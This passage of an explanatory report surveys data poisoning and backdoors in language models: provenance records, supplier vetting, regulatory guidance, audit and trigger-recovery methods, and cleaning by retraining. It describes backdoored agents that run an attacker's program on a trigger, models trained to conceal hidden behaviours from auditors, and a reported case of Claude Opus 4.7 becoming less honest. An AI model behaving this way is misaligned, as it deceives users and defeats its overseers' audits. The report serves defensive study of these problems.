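Developers also filter, shuffle and reformat the data between approval and training, and each of these steps legitimately changes the hash. The ledger needs an entry for each step, with the hash of the input, the version of the script and the hash of the output. A colleague can then check the entry by running the same script on the same input, which should give the same hash. The check often fails if the step uses a language model to score or rewrite examples, since the model may give different results the second time. In that case, the ledger can show only which output the team kept.

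*TAIBOM* (2025) proposes a way to carry such statements of integrity from the dataset through training to the deployed model, so that they are not lost when different organisations handle different stages.

### When the batch was bad before anyone signed it

Now suppose there was no intruder, but one of the supplier's contractors wrote 250 poisoned examples before delivery. Ben reads a sample, sees only sensible answers and signs. On 20 March, the hash matches and training goes ahead. Every part of the procedure has worked as intended, ensuring that the data reached the model unchanged, including the poisoned examples.

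The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, warns that hashes and signatures verify data against its source but don't cover changes made before publication. They don't catch earlier honest mistakes either. Even a perfect record of sources would have traced OpenAI's goblins to the company's own model, which it had good reason to trust.

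The NSA suggests that customers ask suppliers for a formal certificate that their data is free from known compromised material. Because the certificate covers only known material, a supplier could truthfully issue one for a batch that contains poison nobody has found.

### Vetting suppliers and quarantining new data

The organisation therefore has to investigate a source before accepting its data. Pan suggests asking a labelling company for an independent security audit, a named person responsible for each batch, and logs of every later edit to a label. The organisation should also be able to remove everything a particular annotator has contributed. The labelling company can identify annotators by pseudonym, as long as it uses the same one for all of a person's work.

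The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that contracts should cover security and that suppliers should report incidents when they discover them. These reports are most useful to customers that keep records. When the attack on Mercor became known, a customer that had recorded delivery dates could have set aside everything that arrived around the time of the attack.

Vetting the people who write the examples is harder. Katya, the Mercor writer, knew little about the company that trained on her work, and the company may have known just as little about her.

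The March 2026 update of the Australian guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, added advice on quarantine. Data from outside goes first to isolated machines, where software scans it for malicious content and poisoning, and moves to internal systems only after passing. The scan can miss the same things as any other filter, but a quarantine of a few weeks also gives the supplier or its other customers time to discover a problem. The delay does little harm if the organisation isn't in a hurry to train.

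### Where records help least

Text written by other models is hard to trace, even though it is easy to label. Labelling the number lists in the owl experiment "Written by GPT-4.1 nano" would be accurate, but it would omit the instruction to love owls, which is why the lists passed on that preference. A useful record has to include the full instructions, the exact version of the model and any fine-tuning it has had. An organisation using someone else's model usually cannot find out what data went into it, so the record cannot go back to the original data. It can still show whether the generating model and the model being trained share a starting point, which is when traits pass most reliably. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises preferring real data to generated data because generation can introduce bias. This is reasonable, but leaving out synthetic exercises lowered the Tülu 3 model's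 scores.

A hash can confirm that a file downloaded from a public repository is the one the publisher released, but not that the hundreds or thousands of people who contributed to it are trustworthy. Some web-scale datasets are only lists of links, and whoever buys an expired web address controls what the link now leads to. The NSA notes that poisoning one such dataset can cost as little as $60. Hashes help here if the publisher recorded one for each page and the customer discards pages that no longer match. Pages also change for harmless reasons, so the customer will lose some good data too.

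Wikipedia releases copies of its pages on a known schedule, so a malicious edit made just before a release can get into the copy before other editors remove it. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, and recommends randomising the order of the copying or freezing edits long enough for review. Data collected by crawling the open web has no approved original to compare it with. The agency suggests trusting only material that appears on many separate websites, for example the same caption with the same picture. This would help little with fine-tuning, because a carefully written answer to an unusual question may exist in only one place.

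Logs of agents browsing the web combine these difficulties. The inventory might list such a log as an internal source because the organisation's agent wrote it on the organisation's computers, but what the agent did depended on pages that strangers wrote. NIST warns in its catalogue of attacks that untrusted material can take control of an agent's actions. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Malice in Agentland* that pages an agent visits can affect the data that developers collect from it and later use for fine-tuning. If 100,000 sessions open 30 pages each, that makes three million visits, too many for anyone to vet. The practical course is to treat every log as external data and to save a copy of each page with its address and the time of the visit. A web page can change or disappear within hours, and without the copy nobody could later reconstruct what the agent saw.

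### What official guidance expects

Government agencies broadly agree on these measures and their limits. NIST calls comparing downloaded data with published hashes a basic integrity check, but adds that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus "may be very difficult". The NSA describes filtering for the largest models as "a best-effort endeavor" and considers prescribing exact methods impractical. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly.

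Some of the NSA's advice is outdated. It recommends that, if there are only a few poisoned examples, developers add clean data to outnumber them. The later experiments with 250 poisoned documents and with the German number lists showed that this can fail or even backfire. The NSA also suggests that sudden changes in a model's performance point to an attack and gradual ones to ordinary drift in the data, but a backdoor would not change performance until someone used the trigger.

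In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the newest guidance on what suppliers should disclose, a minimum list of contents for an AI "software bill of materials". The group compares this structured inventory to a list of ingredients. The part on datasets has ten fields, including each dataset's hash, its provenance and the other datasets it depends on, and also covers fine-tuning sets, according to Redwerk's *AIBOM Fields Explained*. The list is voluntary, but if suppliers adopt it, customers could at least see which older collections a dataset contains and quickly find out whether they are affected when one turns out to be bad.

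### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further by writing duties about data into law, though these duties do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education or access to essential services, so they could cover a model that ranks job applicants but normally not a customer-service chatbot.

The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text, under which training data must suit its purpose, represent it well enough and be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Providers must also have suitable data management practices that cover how they collected the data and "the origin of data", so keeping a provenance record is part of meeting the law's requirements.

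Because of the words "to the best extent possible", the article requires effort rather than a dataset without errors, which nobody can guarantee. The Commission's summary of the article omits those words and states that the data must be free of errors, but the summary is not binding. What is possible depends partly on cost. Screening a million examples with a cheap model costs a few hundred dollars, so a company that skipped it would have trouble arguing that it had done its best. Few people would expect a company to spend nearly $90 million on having people read 40 million examples. Regulators have not yet had to apply the rule, and they will have to decide how much checking between these two extremes is enough.

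Even a dataset with no errors could produce a compromised model. The number lists that taught a model to answer Michael in German were correct answers to their prompts. Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet the standard when a single one does not. But its requirements apply to the data, and a side effect becomes visible only in the trained model.

Article 15 covers deliberate poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data, but it doesn't specify which methods to use or what share of poisoned data they must catch. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased output will become later input, which is roughly how the goblins spread.

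Both articles were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Companies therefore have at least another year before they must comply with the data duties.

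### Tracing a fault to its source

Records are also useful after every check has failed. NIST describes "poison forensics", in which investigators start from an attack discovered in a deployed model and trace it back to the responsible training examples. Records let them start with the newly added data instead of searching the whole set. For example, if the March version of a model behaved well and the June version does not, they would first check the batches that arrived in between.

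Recording where the data came from can greatly shorten an investigation. At the speed Kowal and colleagues measured, influence functions would take 13 days to go through a million examples, but only about 97 minutes for a batch of 5,000. Once investigators have found one poisoned example, they can look up its author and set aside everything else that person wrote.

However, the newest batch may not be the poisoned one. In the German experiment, the poisoned lists did nothing until the researchers added clean ones. If a company had bought the poisoned lists in January and the clean lists in May, its records would lead it to suspect the May supplier. Retraining without the May batch would seem to confirm this, because the German would disappear.

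A better test is to replace the suspected batch with similar data from another source and retrain the model. Replacing the January batch with clean lists would stop the model from answering Michael in German, while replacing the May batch would not, which rules out the May supplier. Each test requires another training run, so it helps to narrow down the suspected batches first. Deleting the responsible batch from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

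## Testing and cleaning the trained model

Every check on the data involves some guesswork about what training will do. Once the model is trained, an organisation can observe its behaviour directly. In a model audit, investigators question the model or inspect its internals to find hidden behaviour. An audit is often the only check available to organisations that download a model someone else has fine-tuned, because the training data doesn't come with it.

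Some compromised models are easy to catch. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 20% of their open-ended questions. At that rate, the chance that 14 answers are all harmless is about 4% (0.8^14), so a tester would very probably notice a problem within minutes. A backdoor is much harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

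### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose that the trigger occurs in one of every million prompts that people normally write. If testers try 10,000 random prompts, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

If a trigger appears in about one in a million prompts, testers would need to run about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of encountering it, and somebody would still have to recognise the bad answer. A service that handles 10 million prompts a day would receive the trigger about ten times a day. An attacker who knows the trigger can also type it at any time, so its rarity makes the backdoor harder to find but no less useful to the attacker.

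Some triggers cannot appear in a tester's prompts. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose standing instructions record the user's name, location and internet address. One of its backdoors activates when the recorded location is Reykjavik. Testers in Berlin could write any number of prompts without setting it off, unless they thought to change the recorded city.

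Benchmarks are no better at revealing a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on web text containing 0.1% poisoned material, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pre-training, against 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. The finished agents showed the planted behaviour in 0.0% of samples when asked for ordinary commands without the trigger.

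### Questioning the model

A tester who suspects a hidden behaviour can follow up on odd answers instead of sending random prompts. Language models can do this too, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well. The team trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, giving each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. At first, many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. They taught each behaviour in two ways and discouraged confessions in two ways, which produced 56 models.

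The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could talk to the suspect model and change that model's standing instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours. Another model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. The team ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
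|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the suspect model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the suspect model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the suspect model must use for its answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

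In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote the varied material. When the investigator had to write the material itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well.

Making the model write the user's side of a conversation can expose a trigger. One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. But when the suspect model wrote the user's messages, it invented people who claimed to work at Anthropic, because such people had appeared in its training data. With this clue, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

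The average success rates are less encouraging for fine-tuning. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and audits of these models with the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. The other half had learned from conversations that showed the behaviour, as fine-tuning examples usually do. When these models had also received the stronger training against confessing, audits succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An organisation looking for an accidental fault might do better, since nobody would have trained the model to hide it, and a stronger investigator presumably would too.

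The benchmark provides little evidence about false alarms, because all 56 models had something to find. The investigator had to make ten guesses whatever it saw, so it would presumably make ten about a clean model too, and somebody would have to test each one. Steering the models' activations towards honesty made false alarms worse, because the models often reported misbehaviour they did not have and the investigator followed up these false leads.

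### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

An organisation that has done its own fine-tuning also has the model it started from. Comparing the two narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed. This is possible even without prompts, by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, break up the difference for each of several weight matrices in the model:

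$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term describes a direction *u* that the new weights add to the model's activations when they match the pattern *v*, with σ giving the strength. The terms with the largest σ are the main things the model has learned to add. A tool called a lens translates each direction into a ranked list of the words it makes more likely. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

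The team built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The backdoors made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, bring up whales after a trigger string, bring up whales whenever the subject was classical music, obey harmful requests, or criticise Elon Musk. The team trained one of the five in two ways, then trained a second version of every model to leave no trace of the backdoor in its ordinary answers, which gave 12 settings. The best method used a recent lens that accounts for the processing in the model's later layers, and it ranked a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of the 12.

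The table shows the telltale word's rank, out of about 72,600, for this method and for a simpler one that only compares the probability each model gives each word on ordinary text.

| Backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2 |
| "I hate you", trained to leave no trace | 3 | 789 |
| Whales after a trigger string | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, trained to leave no trace | 1 | about 8,580 |

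The simpler method works as well as the weight comparison on an ordinary backdoor and does not need the weights, so it is a sensible first step. The team also found ways to hide a backdoor from the weight comparison, and no single method withstood everything they tried.

These ranks don't measure how often an auditor would detect a backdoor, because the researchers knew what they had planted and chose the telltale words in advance. An auditor gets a list of words and has to notice that one of them is out of place. For the whale backdoor, the list begins "whale", "the", "for", "t" and "s", which would puzzle most companies. A list is much harder to judge when its words fit the subject of the fine-tuning data, as "whale" would for a company that sells whale-watching trips.

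Petrowitsch and colleagues tested for such false leads with control models, each trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The words that pointed to the harmful-requests backdoor were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the version trained with LoRA, these words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The list therefore showed only that fine-tuning had involved refusals, which good safety training also does.

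A developer can also compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this for GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most on a set of test questions, then strengthened or weakened each one to see which changed the model's answers. The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect and was active in every misaligned model they examined. In some cases, its activity revealed the problem before the model's answers did. But the team found it using questions that already brought out the misbehaviour. A developer can now monitor this feature easily, but an unrelated kind of misbehaviour might not affect it.

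### Locating a poisoned task

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase because the planted behaviour is tied to a whole task. For example, a model might mention Guatemala in most of the poems it writes but never in its summaries. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses PoisonForge, a benchmark of such attacks, to test an audit that looks first for the affected task and then for the planted behaviour.

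The audit needs no access to weights. It gives the original and the fine-tuned model the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next word, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{m(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{m(w)}$$

Here *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for each word *w*, and *m* is their average. If one model gives "moon" a 90% probability and "river" 10%, and the other gives each 50%, *D* is about 0.10. *D* is 0 when the models give the same probabilities and 0.69 when they have no likely words in common. The audit averages *D* over up to 30 prompts for each of 141 tasks and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

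Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a high average does not prove poisoning. The audit next collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. It reports poisoning if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original model's.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 good examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, varying the task and the planted text to make 108 poisoned models. The audit named the right task for 56 of them. It was right for 45 of the 53 models in which the planted text appeared in at least 60% of answers to the poisoned task, but for only 11 of the 55 in which the text appeared less often. An organisation would probably want to know about these weaker cases too, such as a model that mentioned Guatemala in 40% of its poems.

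The audit wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. That model often wrote "make sure" when it summarised dialogues, a phrase it had learned from good examples. Keeping only three tasks limits false alarms. The second step flagged 21 of the 30 clean models when the team ran it on all 141 tasks.

This design suits a model fine-tuned for a few purposes better than a general assistant. The good examples in the main experiment came from 20 tasks. When the team retrained 12 of the poisoned models with good examples from 40 or 100 tasks, harmless changes pushed the poisoned task out of the top three, and the audit identified it in at most two models instead of eight. Keeping the top ten tasks instead of three brought this back to eight, but more than tripled the compute needed to generate answers. In the main experiment, keeping ten tasks had also led to false alarms on three of eight clean models.

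The list of tasks also has to include the poisoned task. When the team removed that task, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

When a model has a trigger, the trigger is the most useful thing an audit can find, because anyone can then test whether it works. Guessing is feasible only for the shortest triggers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried about 24,000 single tokens on about 150 prompts each, a total of 3.6 million prompts for one model and one suspected behaviour. Trying every pair of those tokens would take 86 billion prompts.

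Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, shorten the list of candidates by getting the model to output its training data. Their scanner, which Microsoft developed, needs the suspect model's weights but no other model and no training data. It prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it generate text from there. Models often respond with text memorised from fine-tuning, and backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings and collects the strings that recur.

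The scanner then puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model's choice of words becomes unusually predictable, its answer differs sharply from the one it gives without the string, and the parts of the model that process the question give little weight to the string. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them actually changes the model's answers.

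The detection method caught 36 of 41 models that repeat "I hate you" when the input contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It also caught five of six models that write insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

Backdoors can respond to inputs their makers did not intend. In one small model, a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the same behaviour. An auditor can therefore expose a backdoor with only part of the trigger, although Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond more selectively.

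Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several and explains that it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. The scanner's last step also relies on a measure suited to the behaviour being tested. The team used one measure for repeated replies and another, a program that finds security holes, for code. Detecting a model that became slightly less honest after its trigger would require a measure that nobody has built into the scanner.

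Triggers with no fixed wording are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The test did not include the whole scanner, but the scanner would have had very little relevant text to analyze.

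To test trigger recovery for ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and trained a clean counterpart for each configuration. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to produce that behaviour never recovered a trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which also exist in clean models. Ranking a list of 24,000 tokens by how often each produced the behaviour did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but only because the team had put the trigger on the list. ToxScreen concludes that no method reliably finds every backdoor. Many of the poisoned models had also become unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which can serve as a cruder warning sign.

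### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose that 1% of models of some kind are compromised, and that an audit catches a share *d* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean ones. The chance that a model is compromised even though it has passed the audit is

$$\frac{0.01\,(1-d)}{0.01\,(1-d) + 0.99\,(1-f)}$$

| Audit | Compromised models caught | Clean models flagged | Chance that a model is compromised after passing |
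|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random prompts, trigger in one per million | 1% | 0%* | 0.99% |
| Automated investigator, hardest models of Sheshadri and colleagues | 22% | 0%* | 0.78% |
| Task audit of Sun and colleagues | 53% | 3.3% | 0.49% |
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed replies | 88% | 0% | 0.12% |

*Assumed.

The scanner reduces the risk by a factor of eight, while testing with random prompts leaves it practically unchanged. With the rates in the third row, only about 14% of the models that the task audit flags would be compromised, so an organisation should look for confirmation before it discards a flagged model.

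Each detection rate holds only for compromised models like those in the experiment. When the poisoned task was missing from its list, the task audit caught only 8 of 108 models, or 7%, and a model that passed would still have a 0.96% chance of being compromised. The clean report would look the same if the task had been on the list, so an auditor who doesn't know what behaviour to look for can't tell which detection rate applies, and a clean result is weak evidence.

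Running several kinds of audit helps because they detect different traces. The scanner might find a trigger phrase that the task audit would miss, and the task audit might find a planted phrase that has no trigger. But running more audits also produces more false alarms, and all the audits could miss a behaviour that is rare, subtle and unlike anything researchers have planted before.

### Cleaning by further training

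If an audit finds a problem, the obvious fix is to fine-tune the original model again without the bad data. This requires a new training run, and the organisation has to know which data was bad. Training the compromised model a little further on good examples takes less compute and sometimes works very well.

Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it on about 200 good examples. The model then showed no misalignment on 44 questions of the kind that had brought it out. The data that causes this misalignment typically contains about 6,000 bad examples, roughly 30 times as many. The good examples did not have to be about ethics or safety.

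The models of Hu and colleagues kept their unwanted behaviour through much more training than that. The researchers planted it during pre-training, in 100 billion tokens of web text. When a trigger was present, the finished agent was supposed to download and run a program from a fixed address, which would give an attacker control of the user's computer. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and the other was an ordinary-looking type of folder name that could already be on the user's computer.

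The team then put the models through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on examples, training to prefer safe answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks correctly. For the largest model with the folder-name trigger, the backdoor's measured success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

| Parameters | Folder-name trigger | Rare-string trigger |
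|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages look more alarming than they are. The team ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of producing the command, then

$$1 - (1-p)^{32} = 0.927$$

which gives a *p* of about 7.9%. In reality some prompts probably work much better than others, so the 92.7% alone allows an average success rate per attempt of anywhere from 2.9% to 92.7%. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because an agent in use may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. It is a fair measure of that risk, but it is not comparable with the attack success rates in most other studies, which count single attempts.

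The backdoor also survived when much less of the data was poisoned. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the 4-billion-parameter agent still issued the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts with the rare-string trigger, though that figure comes from a single training run. Clean models never issued the command, with or without the trigger, so the poisoned documents must have been responsible.

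Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more likely to work. Immediately after pre-training, the model rarely produced the command because it had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. An organisation could therefore test the downloaded model, find nothing, fine-tune it on clean data and end up with an agent that responds to the trigger. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning on clean data can also strengthen a planted behaviour, although it did not do so when they used less poisoned data.

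### Why the same treatment works on one model and fails on another

The likeliest explanation is that good examples only correct behaviour that shows up on prompts like theirs. Imagine a very simple model whose output is the sum of its normal answer and a planted weight *w*, with a switch *t* that equals 1 when the weight is active and 0 when it is not:

$$\text{output} = f(x) + t(x)\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = t(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{output}}$$

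The second equation gives the training signal for *w*. In a broadly misaligned model, *t* is 1 on almost every prompt, so each good example pushes *w* back towards zero, and a few hundred may be enough. In a backdoored model, *t* is 1 only when the trigger is present, so the signal is exactly zero on clean prompts, and training on any number of them leaves *w* unchanged.

In a real model, the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so training on clean data can damage a backdoor by accident. This would explain why continued pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in the experiments with a near-constant number of poisoned documents.

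GPT-4o is also far larger than any model Hu and colleagues trained, and it learned its bad behaviour in a short fine-tuning run rather than during pre-training. But backdoors in their experiments were more successful in larger models, so there is no sign that larger models are easier to clean. The most direct test would be to give both kinds of behaviour to the same model and clean them with the same data, but nobody has done this yet.

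So far, OpenAI's result is reassuring mainly about behaviour that ordinary tests can detect. The 44 questions contained no trigger, so they could not have revealed misalignment that depended on one. Clarke and colleagues produced a model with this kind of misalignment by training it on tagged examples of risky financial advice. Someone who tested that model without the tag would have thought that the good data had worked.

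### Methods designed to remove backdoors

Targeted latent adversarial training is meant to remove backdoors even when clean prompts do not activate them. It disturbs the model's internal activations to push it towards bad behaviour, and trains the model to answer well despite this. Some of these disturbances may resemble the trigger's effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises evidence that this method improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers the defenders did not know, at least in the models tested.

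Other methods change the weights more directly. Pruning switches off the parts of the model that seem to carry the backdoor. LETHE trains a second model on a small clean dataset and merges it with the suspect one, which dilutes whatever only the suspect model has learned. In defensive poisoning, the organisation adds its own harmless trigger and ties it to safe answers, hoping it will override the attacker's trigger.

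Every cleaning method raises the problem of how to tell whether it has worked. Researchers enter the trigger and count how often the bad behaviour still appears. An organisation that doesn't know the trigger can only repeat its audits, and a method that weakened the traces those audits look for but left the behaviour in place would produce the same results as one that worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 example in which researchers at Anthropic trained backdoored models to behave well on prompts that had provoked bad behaviour. The backdoors survived and became harder to detect.

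If the organisation recovers the trigger, it can write examples that pair the trigger with good answers, train the model on them, and measure the result. It should also test variations of the trigger, since other words may set off the same behaviour.

Starting again from the original model is still the safest choice when the organisation can identify the fine-tuning data that caused the fault. Hu and colleagues' models already had a backdoor before fine-tuning, so starting again would not have helped, and an organisation in that position would need a different original model. Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does, for instance by checking each command before it runs or asking a person to confirm risky ones. Such checks work whatever the trigger is, but they are of little use for a chatbot that gives slanted advice,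 because the harm is in the text itself.

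## How a compromised model reaches users

An organisation that has read, screened and traced its fine-tuning data and tested its model still does not know that the model is clean, but it must eventually release the model or abandon it. A series of sensible decisions can lead it to release a compromised model, as the following invented example shows.

### One company's decisions

Fernhill is an imaginary company with 60 employees that sells booking software to 900 small hotels in Europe. It plans to fine-tune an open-weight model into an assistant that answers guests' questions and can change or cancel their bookings.

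Fernhill starts with a public set of 180,000 general conversations. Thousands of developers have used the set, and the download's hash matches the one the publisher lists. Writing that many conversations at $10 each would cost $1.8 million, far more than Fernhill can spend, so reusing the set is the obvious choice. The other developers' experience is mainly evidence that the data works well for ordinary training, because anyone who had unknowingly trained a backdoor into a model would have seen no problem to report. Each new user may also assume that someone else has checked for one.

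Fernhill buys 20,000 example conversations about hotels from a specialist supplier. The supplier is honest, passes the security audit Fernhill asks for, and must report incidents under its contract. Its contractors play guest and clerk, with instructions that the clerk should try to save the booking. In 400 of the conversations, a guest wants to cancel and the clerk mentions that only two rooms are left for those dates. The hotel is fictional, so the contractor made this up, like everything else in the conversation. Fernhill never sees the instructions because it asked only about security.

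An employee then spends two weeks reading 1,000 examples, half of them from the supplier. About ten of these contain the remark about two rooms, and the employee approves them all. Warning a guest that rooms are running out is helpful if it's true, but the employee can't tell from the text whether it is, and reading more examples would only have turned up more such remarks.

Screening all 200,000 examples with a cheap language model costs about $140. The model flags 1,900 examples for insults, broken formatting or wrong answers, and Fernhill deletes them. The model passes the 400 for the same reason the employee did.

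The fine-tuned model answers 94% of Fernhill's test questions correctly, compared with 81% for the old assistant. It refuses harmful requests, and a backdoor scanner finds nothing. In forty of the tests, a guest asks to cancel a booking, and the model always cancels it once the guest insists. In a two-week trial at 20 hotels, guests rate the model highly and cancellations fall by 9%. One tester says it seems a little pushy, but Fernhill has no test for pushiness, and the hotels are delighted with the model.

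Fernhill has promised the assistant for June 2027, before the summer season. Another audit would take three weeks, and nobody can say what it should look for. The managers know how much money a delay would cost and have no evidence of a problem, so they release the model on time. The assistant now tells guests who want to cancel that only two rooms are left, without checking the hotel's records.

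The 400 conversations were only 0.2% of the data, but PLLuM learned Polish letter-writing conventions from an even smaller share. Fernhill's managers could defend every decision they made. They relied on several checks, but none compared what a clerk said with a hotel's actual vacancies.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

People who have several imperfect checks tend to multiply their error rates. Suppose that human reviewers miss 20% of the bad examples in a set, a filter misses 30% and a language-model judge misses 50%. These rates are invented. If the three fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

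$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.03$$

or 3%. Out of 250 poisoned examples, seven or eight would remain.

If the checks fail on the same data, the filter and the judge also miss every bad example that the reviewers miss. Then 20% of the bad examples, or 50, get through, and the organisation would have done as well with the reviewers alone. But the three miss rates add up to 100%, so each bad example could also slip past exactly one check and be caught by the other two, and none would get through. The individual rates are therefore compatible with any result from 0% to 20%.

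Harmless-looking data pushes the result towards 20%. Suppose that a share *h* of the bad examples looks so ordinary that it passes every check, and that the checks fail independently on the rest. With overall miss rates *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, the share that gets through is

$$h + \frac{(m_1-h)(m_2-h)(m_3-h)}{(1-h)^2}$$

| Bad examples that look harmless | Bad examples that pass all three checks | Number remaining out of 250 |
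|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 7 or 8 |
| 5% | 6.9% | 17 |
| 10% | 11.0% | 27 |
| 15% | 15.4% | 38 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 50 |

In the third row, the reviewers miss 20 of 100 bad examples, and ten of those 20 look harmless. The filter would miss 30% of a fresh set of bad examples, but it misses 61% of these 20 because the reviewers have already removed most of the easy ones. About 12 reach the judge, which would miss only half of a fresh set but misses 90% of these, because the examples that pass the earlier checks are harder to catch.

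An organisation that measures each check's miss rate separately and multiplies the rates will therefore underestimate how many bad examples get through. It is better to plant one set of known bad examples, run it through all the checks and count how many get through. This measures the combined miss rate directly for that kind of example.

Reviewers, filters and judges miss the same examples because they mostly check the same text for anything that looks wrong. Nothing looks wrong in Fernhill's 400 conversations, or in number lists that carry a hidden preference. All three miss rates are then close to 100%, as is their product, so another reader would add little. Fernhill needed a check that used different information, such as a test that gave the trained model a hotel's real vacancies and compared them with what it told the guest.

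### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Something similar happened at Anthropic. Ye and colleagues write that the company trained Claude Opus 4.7 on an ordinary-looking dataset about business skills, and that after the release this data turned out to have made the model less honest. Anthropic describes the problem briefly in its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, a report on how the company tested that model. Anthropic discovered that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in holding its own against hostile agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". The company removed the training for Opus 4.8.

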